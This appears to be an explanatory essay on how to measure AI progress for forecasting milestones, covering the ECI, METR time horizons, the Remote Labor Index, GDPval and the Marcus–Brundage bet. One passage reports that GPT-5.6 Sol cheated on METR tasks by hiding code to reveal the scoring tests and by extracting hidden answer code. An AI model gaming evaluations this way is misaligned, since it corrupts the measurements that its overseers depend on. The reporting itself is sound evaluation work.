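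*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models on six benchmarks. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning about short stories) had a correlation of about +0.5. In a selected group of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64, so the models that were better at mathematics tended to be worse at the stories. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size.

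Combining the scores would not have helped much with the smaller group. If two scores have equal variance and a correlation of *r*, their average has a correlation of √((1 + *r*)/2) with each of them. For *r* = −0.64 this is 0.42, and Sha and Zhao prove that no other positive weighting gives a higher correlation with both. Whether MATH tracks general capability therefore depends on which models are being compared.

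An index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Two of the leaderboard's six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so a plain average counted nearly the same information twice. The model with the best average came 441st in mathematics. Ho and colleagues note a similar problem with the ECI, where splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. They repeated their analysis 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks, and the estimated rate of progress hardly changed, with a median of 0.54 units a year against 0.55 in the full data. This suggests that no single benchmark drives the trend. Resampling can't show the effect of adding kinds of test that the whole collection lacks, and Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning and lacks realism.

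Even a correlation that survives all these checks need not come from a single ability. Krakauer separates the statistical fact that test scores rise together from the psychological claim that one capacity makes them do so. Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, showed in 1916 that the statistical pattern can arise if each test draws on many small abilities and some of those abilities are shared between tests. Epoch AI makes the same distinction for models by describing two possible worlds, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so a developer who improves it gets better results everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want all of them.

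Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not by itself produce exceptional mathematics. It gives more weight to how much developers spend on specialised training data, which would be less necessary if improvement in one area spread easily to others. Krakauer looks for separate abilities in the correlations that remain after removing the first component. These were mostly negative, averaging −0.24, which he reads as a sign of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor, but removing the component would itself produce a similar average. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, the scores left over for each model must add up to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. Better evidence comes from the pairs that stayed positively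 correlated, such as competition mathematics with GPQA and school arithmetic with short programming tasks, although 19 models are too few to be confident about either.

For someone choosing a milestone, the deep and contingent views differ in what they imply about tasks that nobody has tested. If the deep view is right, a big rise in GPQA scores should come with improvement at, say, planning a laboratory's budget, whereas under the contingent view it may not, unless some developer has worked on budgets. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and has no leaked questions, then checking whether it correlates with other benchmarks. This is hard because outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing what it was trained on. The search would also be biased, because benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention.

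The single scale works worst when people are added to it. Most people solve ARC-AGI's puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than chance on GPQA, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so one set of benchmark difficulties can't fit both groups. A version of the index with four skill axes, fitted to results up to August 2026, places the best models above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning but below human experts on abstract puzzles. However, it has scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and its axes are stable only under extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill. Ho and colleagues accept that capability is not really one number. They chose the simplest model to see whether it would be informative, and they suggest versions with several dimensions as future work. Until one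 of those is reliable, it would be a mistake to call any ECI value "human level".

### What a point on the scale is worth

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, this means that each extra ECI point multiplies the odds, score / (1 − score), by the same factor on any one benchmark. For GPQA, with the rough slope above, the factor is about 1.17, so going from 60% to 65% takes less than two ECI points and going from 90% to 95% takes about five.

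That result depends on using an S-shaped (logistic) curve. With the original bent line, both gains would require the same increase in capability. Ho and colleagues also tried the bent line, and it fitted the data about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation against 86.4% for the logistic curve. We therefore can't tell from the scores which scale has equal steps.

Epoch AI replies that linear growth in the ECI doesn't imply linear growth on other measures. When it launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Steady progress on the ECI therefore meant exponential growth in the time horizon, and neither is obviously the true rate of progress. The index also doesn't measure how much five points matter to an employer or a biosecurity official.

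This problem affects claims about the speed of progress but not rankings, since stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the models. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models grew by 0.35 units a year until about spring 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. On a differently stretched scale, the acceleration could be larger or smaller. METR's time horizons provide some evidence that the acceleration is real, since their doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in the same year. But their growth is steady only on a logarithmic scale, and using that scale is also a choice.

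### When one benchmark is enough

A forecaster who wants to use one benchmark as a stand-in for general capability should check a few things first:

- It should agree with other benchmarks among models of similar age and size, ideally dozens of them. A high correlation across six years of models is weak evidence.
- It should agree across developers as well as within one company's range, because of effects like Claudiness.
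- The models under comparison should score somewhere in the middle. Near 0% or 100%, a large difference in capability makes little difference to the score.
- Its questions should cover a suitable range of difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off: similar questions separate models sharply over a short range, while varied ones cover a longer range with more noise, unless there are many of them.

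GPQA did well on the third check in 2024 but fails it now. Given the rough slope above, a model needs to gain about 18 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% after rescaling, which is 40% to 85% in raw scores. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained about 13 points a year, so GPQA could separate them well for only about a year and a half.

An index is better for comparisons over a longer period or between models that took different tests, but worse for narrow questions. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very good in its own field, so cybersecurity tests, or Epoch AI's separate cyber index, are more useful to anyone worried about attacks on computer networks.

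An index is also awkward to bet on. A model needs at least four usable benchmark scores before it gets an ECI, which can delay the result. Epoch AI refits the whole index as data arrives, so a model's ECI can change slightly without new tests of that model. The two anchor models may change too. Two people betting on whether any model will reach an ECI of 175 by the end of 2027 should agree in advance which day to read the score and what happens if Epoch AI has changed the scale by then.

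## Using the length of tasks a system can finish

An ECI of 175 means little to anyone who doesn't follow the index. A time horizon is easier to interpret because it is measured in hours of human work. METR's 50% time horizon for a model is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model can finish about half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they finish, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

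### From timing people to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built the first version from 170 tasks, mostly in software. In one of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, the model has to say which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The method has four steps:

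1. Skilled people attempt each task, usually with the same instructions as the AI. METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times through a *harness*, meaning the software, prompts and tools that let it act. An automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
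3. A program fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

The curve is logistic, like the one behind the ECI:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)</sup>)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This method measures a task's difficulty by the time people needed to finish it, whereas in the ECI difficulty is estimated from models' scores.

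Take Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. We can use these two points to estimate its chance of finishing an eight-hour task:

1. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so β(ln 289 − ln 27) = ln 4. This gives β ≈ 0.585.
2. Eight hours is 480 minutes, and 0.585 × (ln 289 − ln 480) ≈ −0.297.
3. The formula turns −0.297 into a chance of about 43%.

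With this slope, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.5. The 43% estimate is uncertain because METR's 95% interval for the 289-minute estimate ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours. If we keep the slope fixed, the chance of success ranges from 30% to 64% across that interval.

Claude Opus 4.5's 43% chance of success on eight-hour tasks is an average, and its chance also varies from task to task. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was then a little over two hours, did on tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

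### How far to trust the curve

The calculation assumes that the curve has the right shape between and beyond the points we used. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by letting the relation between human time and difficulty for AI bend to fit the data. Difficulty hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Elsewhere it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Our example lies almost entirely in the range where METR's assumption looks reasonable, but the same formula would be unreliable for five-minute tasks.

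The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a different curve in 2025. He suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of going wrong in each minute of a task, so that its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. For Claude Opus 4.5, that amount would be 289 minutes. Its success rate would then be 32% on eight-hour tasks, where METR's curve gives 43%, and 94% on 27-minute tasks, where METR's gives 80%. Ord's curve is probably too steep for a varied set of tasks. If a model always fails some short tasks and always completes some long ones, its average success rate will fall more slowly than his simple version predicts. GPT-5, for example, always failed some tasks and always completed others of similar length. Ord's idea may still describe how agents fail within one kind of work, where each extra step is another chance to make a fatal mistake.

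Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI progress, objects that a system that succeeds half the time isn't reliable enough for most uses. The 80% horizon only partly answers him, because failing one time in five is still too often for work such as accounting. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. The formula gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which is not a credible estimate. METR also notes that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If so, the 50% trend is informative even for people who need reliable systems, although they will have to wait longer.

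### Wording a milestone in hours

A time horizon suits comparisons over many years. As Steve Newman noted in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, nobody had written a test that was easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six years later. METR could compare them by combining three sets of tasks on one scale based on how long the tasks take humans. The scale has no top score, so a horizon can in principle grow from seconds to months.

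Measuring tasks in hours also makes it easier to justify a threshold. Kwa and colleagues used one month of work, or 167 hours, as a landmark partly because new employees start to be useful around then. A threshold of 90% on GPQA would be difficult to justify in a similar way.

A milestone such as "80% success on eight-hour tasks" needs both the success rate and the task length. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was nearly eleven. If horizons double every four months, an elevenfold increase takes about 14 months, so if a milestone omits the success rate, people could disagree by more than a year about when a model reached it.

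The phrase is also ambiguous. It could mean that the fitted 80% horizon is at least eight hours, which depends partly on how the model does on much shorter tasks, or that the model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at tasks that take people about eight hours. A clearer version would be "METR reports an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours for a publicly available model, counting attempts that involved cheating as failures." The parties should also name the set of tasks, because METR sometimes changes it.

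### The trend so far

The horizons in the table come from Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) released in January. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives those for Claude Mythos Preview and takes them from a press report.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
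|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

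The first four values predate 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is small compared with the intervals.

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019. On the enlarged set of tasks, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Growth seems to have sped up, but the size of the speedup depends on the choice of tasks, since the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the original set. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

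Even so, METR is more confident about the trend than about any one model's horizon. Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. If METR chose tasks that are easy for AI, it would overestimate every model's horizon, but its estimate of the growth from one model to the next might still be about right. A milestone such as "the horizon doubles within six months" would therefore depend less on the choice of tasks than one that names a fixed length.

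In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, wrote that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

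### Too few long tasks

An evaluator can put an upper limit on a model's horizon only by finding tasks it fails. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of METR's hardest tasks, which is why its interval reaches 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned at the time that the measurement was extremely noisy.

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, compared with 14 in the original set. According to Metavert's figures, only five take 16 hours or more. METR measured human times for just five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the enlarged set was nearly saturated. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

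The warning affects our example milestone because, if the usual ratio of four to six holds, a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours will have a 50% horizon of 32 to 48 hours. With Claude Opus 4.5's flatter curve, the 50% horizon would be about 86 hours. Time Horizon 1.1 couldn't measure any of these values reliably, so whoever sets the milestone should expect to judge it on newer tasks.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how much can depend on a few long tasks. When METR (2026) tested the model in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run through the same type of harness. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to score it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon under three rules:

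| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the horizon if the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that the highest estimate equals nearly seven working weeks.

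METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, which makes the two larger estimates hard to believe. But if two people had bet on whether a model would reach a 24-hour horizon by July, without agreeing on how to treat cheating, each could have claimed to have won.

### Whose hours, and what kind of work

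METR based its task lengths on the times of skilled people who were new to the tasks, whereas most professionals know their own projects well. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some jobs from METR's own software projects, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer.

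METR's professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at tasks outside the very short set, so a 50% success rate is closer to human performance than it sounds. METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only, so someone who gave up after ten hours wouldn't make the task count as longer. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the sample of people was very small and biased towards METR's peers.

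Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. He quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: a program can score every task, no other people or AI agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes are seldom costly. To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and the cleaner ones. This is reasonable evidence that the trend holds, at least for moderately messy tasks, but it doesn't help much with work whose quality no program can score. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

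The tasks are also mostly about software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A horizon measured on software is therefore weak evidence of how long a legal or medical task AI can handle.

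Success on real work looks much lower, even within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users.

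In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from such data that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He says that a horizon predicted from the ECI is 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure. Part of that gap comes from using a prediction, since METR's measured 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours, or 15 times OpenAI's figure. The difference between contractors and maintainers could account for most of the gap that remains if OpenAI's estimates assume people who know the code. This comparison is loose because the models and dates differ, but Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of an employee's ordinary work.

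He also argues that progress on real work is much slower than the benchmark trend, but whether that's true depends on the success rate. If we draw METR's kind of curve through OpenAI's two figures for each month, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are crude, and the 80% values are far below two hours, the bottom of the range of task lengths we used. But if the pattern is real, METR's finding that both horizons grow at similar rates may not hold for real work, and a forecaster who needs dependable systems shouldn't rely on the 50% trend.

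## Using completed projects and solved problems

METR's tasks can take a person many hours, but a program scores most of them. Paid work, by contrast, usually ends when a client or colleague accepts the result. A milestone that uses a completed project, or *project-completion test*, is met in the same way.

Such a test covers abilities that an exam leaves out. The system has to plan the work, notice its own mistakes and hand over something usable. Noticing mistakes matters because they can add up over a long project. On GPQA, a model that is right nine times in ten scores 90%. Suppose a project has 20 steps, the model gets each one right nine times in ten, and any uncorrected mistake spoils the result. Its chance of success is then 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 12%. If it catches and repairs half of its mistakes, the chance rises to 36%. The odds are better on real projects, where many mistakes are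 minor, but a system that can't check its work will still do much worse on them than its exam scores suggest.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that people had already completed, mostly as freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, based on photographs. Half of the projects took more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200.

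An AI agent receives the brief and the input files. Three trained graders compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed marking scheme for each project, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

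In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5%. These were mostly cheap ones, together worth about 1.2% of what the freelancers had charged for the whole set. Agents did well at sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts. Many of their failures were basic. One video lasted eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes, and a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work.

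The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 the top score on the Remote Labor Index was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Better models explain only part of the rise, because the test conditions also improved. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. Later agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also criticised each piece of work until it approved it or the budget ran out, which helped because agents tend to overrate their own work. The budget rose too, from the $30 per project listed in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. If someone had bet on "15% on the Remote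 Labor Index" without fixing these conditions, the result would have depended partly on how much time, software and money the evaluators gave the agents.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. This figure doesn't establish that graders agree on which work deserves to pass. Two graders who each accepted 3% of the work at random would still agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Whether they agree on this will matter more as pass rates rise, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex.

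The Remote Labor Index covers a narrower range of work than its name suggests. It excludes projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months for a result, so a system could pass every project and still be a poor tutor or project manager. Because graders had to be able to see or hear each product in a web browser, the collection also overrepresents design, video and audio.

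Time horizons don't work on this collection. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that had taken the freelancers longer. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A milestone measured in hours may therefore suit software much better than remote work in general.

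### Office tasks compared blind

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's test of office work. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment firm has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The professionals could sometimes have guessed which work was the model's, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, according to Brand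 and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%.

In that same month, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%. GDPval's tasks are much shorter than those in the Remote Labor Index, and they mostly involve producing documents and spreadsheets, which models handle better than video or 3D design. They are also unusually tidy, since each comes as a single complete instruction, with no client to question and no old files to search. Brand and Burnham expect that an AI that did well on all such tasks would change how people work, with more time going into planning and checking, but would not replace whole jobs.

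Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much detailed instructions help by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length. They removed details such as where to find a figure, how to approach the problem and how to format the answer. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled especially to work out the missing context. The shortened version is probably a better test of whether AI can replace an office worker, because working out what the boss wants is part of most jobs.

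### An employer's own work

A test can use an organisation's current work instead of a standard collection of tasks. In early 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over parts of his job to AI, including rebuilding the web interface of an economic model and turning a dataset into a publishable article. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the AI failed all of the tasks. They extended his experiment to more of Epoch's regular work, testing six models on 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the points on average.

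That 65% is partial credit, not the share of tasks the models finished. When Hong later tried the two models' successors, neither met the standard for an employee. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, but a colleague who receives two thirds of a good article still has to write the rest, and may have to redo it all. A project-completion test should count only work that someone accepts in full.

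In research, the scientist who asked the question is another natural judge. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had asked the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and scientists may be hard on answers that differ from their own. Still, a test that checked only whether the code ran might have recorded two successes.

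Epoch AI welcomes the formation of CRUX, a collaboration of researchers who test AI in real settings where nobody can define success neatly or grade it automatically. CRUX also gathers one-off experiments like Ho's, which should make it easier to see whether their results agree. Epoch AI suggests using judges from fields where people already assess each other's work. This worked at least once, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'.

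### Problems that nobody has solved

Solving an open mathematics problem is a project with an unusually clear end. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, chosen so that a program can check any proposed solution. Because nobody knows the answers, a model can't have memorised them. The failed attempts also show that the questions are hard for human experts.

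The percentage of these problems solved is a poor measure of progress, because they differ so much that solving one may not indicate whether a model can solve another. Epoch AI treats each problem as a separate case study. It also has a larger set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget. That result includes how many problems the model tried and roughly what resources it had, which announcements that an AI has proved a theorem rarely include.

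Solving an open problem is strong evidence of mathematical ability. It is weaker evidence that an AI can run a research programme, because people had already found the problem, stated it precisely and decided that it was worth solving. Requiring automatic checking further limits which problems can be used, because many good research questions have no answer that a program could check.

### How the grading changes the answer

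The same work can pass or fail depending on what the judges have to decide. GPT-5 beat the human expert in 39% of GDPval comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. When other experts reviewed a sample of the losing work, they rated only about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic. If the sample was typical, at most about 18% of GPT-5's work was unusable, and it would have scored at least 82% if the judges had only decided whether they could use the work. An employer deciding whether to replace an expert needs the 39% figure, but one without access to an expert may care more about the 82%. About 3% of the losses were catastrophic, for example because the advice was dangerous, and in some jobs that would matter more than either percentage.

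Automatic grading can mislead in a less obvious way. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with the human graders' overall pass rate of about 3% for four older models. It then applied the judge to two newer ones:

| Model | Human graders' pass rate | AI judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

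The judge ranked the models almost correctly but exaggerated the improvement, which is the quantity a forecaster usually wants. One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client had asked for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around, and today's agents are weak at using 3D software. An AI judge is therefore likely to miss the same faults that an AI worker does.

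Many coding benchmarks count a change as successful if it passes the project's tests, but METR has found that AI-written code can pass and still not be something the project's maintainers would merge (accept into the shared code). Tests check what the program does on particular inputs, but maintainers also have to read the code, explain it to others and change it later. If the question is whether AI can contribute to software without someone fixing its work afterwards, the milestone should be a merged change, or at least a maintainer's judgment that they would merge it.

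Human acceptance is also an imperfect standard. GDPval's experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and the AI grader that Patwardhan and colleagues trained agreed with them 66% of the time. Close results on such a test therefore mean little, and it is worth paying for several judges before settling a bet.

### How a success can mislead

In Second Thoughts, Newman argues that milestones which require something to happen just once are especially open to flukes and loose wording. His example is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book of stories, poems and aphorisms by a simple program called Racter. A forecaster who had chosen "an AI publishes a book" as a milestone would have had to declare it reached that year, decades before any program could write a decent novel. Newman would exclude results that people value only because a machine produced them, and he would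 be much more impressed by several successes in different fields than by one.

Racter's book was at least easy to inspect, but the failures behind an announced success are harder to see. If a system has a 2% chance of solving any given problem and its developer tries 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or 87%. The developer may well publish only a success. The result would be real, but readers would greatly overestimate the system's reliability. Fixing the list of problems in advance, as the Erdős run did, avoids this.

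AI produced a port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in 11 days with one engineer supervising. The port was 535,496 lines long. This one success shows that a project of that size is possible, but we can't infer from it how often such projects fail or what would have happened without the engineer. A port is also unusually well specified, because the new program should do what the old one does, and anyone can run both and compare the results. Someone designing a product from scratch would have to decide what it should do. Epoch AI similarly says that, among other software projects that would take people weeks, the ones that now seem within reach of AI tend to come with very precise specifications.

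Human help is hard to define and even harder to record. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a long general instruction to check its files for errors before submitting them, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. It seems fair to treat this instruction as part of the system, since the same text works for every task. A hint about one particular spreadsheet is different, because someone would have to supply a new hint for the next one. Choosing the best of several attempts counts as human help only if a person does the choosing. Most human novelists have an editor, but Newman would bar his AI novelist from having a human one because it would be too hard to tell whose work the book was.

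Credit for a discovery raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). "Helped discover" could be true on either account. A milestone that required an AI to make a discovery would be left in dispute unless it specified how much the AI could be given beforehand and who would examine the records.

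Tests that draw on a live market have the same flaw as Newman's count of open software requests, because clients would soon stop advertising the freelance jobs that AI did well. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was already shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. The Remote Labor Index avoids the problem by keeping the same 240 projects, but they will become less like the jobs clients advertise. For software projects, Newman passes on David Glazer's suggestion to count the requests that AI has resolved without human help instead of the ones it could still resolve. This count measures the combined effect of all the tools in use, with some delay, so it is more useful for judging economic impact than for judging a new model.

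### The ten tasks of the Marcus–Brundage bet

In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on a bet that raises nearly all of these difficulties. Marcus doubted that AI would soon become general, while Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected rapid progress. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. He put up $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000, so the bet favours him only if his chance of winning is above about 91%.

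Four of the tasks come from a bet that Marcus offered Elon Musk in 2022. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, listed five conditions, of which an AI would have to meet three. The remaining condition was cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, but the later bet left out physical tasks so that it wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

The table shortens the ten tasks. The last two columns suggest one weakness in each and one possible repair.

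| Task | A weakness | A tighter version |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers | Nobody has said how to test "when to laugh" | Judges write questions about the film before the system sees it |
| Answer questions about a new novel reliably | "Reliably" has no number | Require 95% on questions that careful readers get right |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without hallucinations | One good piece could be the best of fifty | Judges name the subjects and read only the first draft |
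| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | The developer might choose a game that suits the system | Judges pick ten games released after the system |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | The facts and arguments may arrive already sorted | Supply a raw case file, and have lawyers compare the briefs blind |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description | Nobody can prove that code has no bugs, and a detailed description may do much of the design | Start from a non-expert's request, then use the program for a month |
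| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement | "Little" could include an editor | Publish every human instruction and edit |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement | Novelty may impress the judges | Mix the scripts with nominated ones and hide the authors |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | Scientists may dispute the credit and take decades to judge the importance | Record what the system was given, and name a panel to assess it |
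| Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can verify | The computer may verify a different theorem from the one in the paper | A mathematician checks the formal statement against the original |

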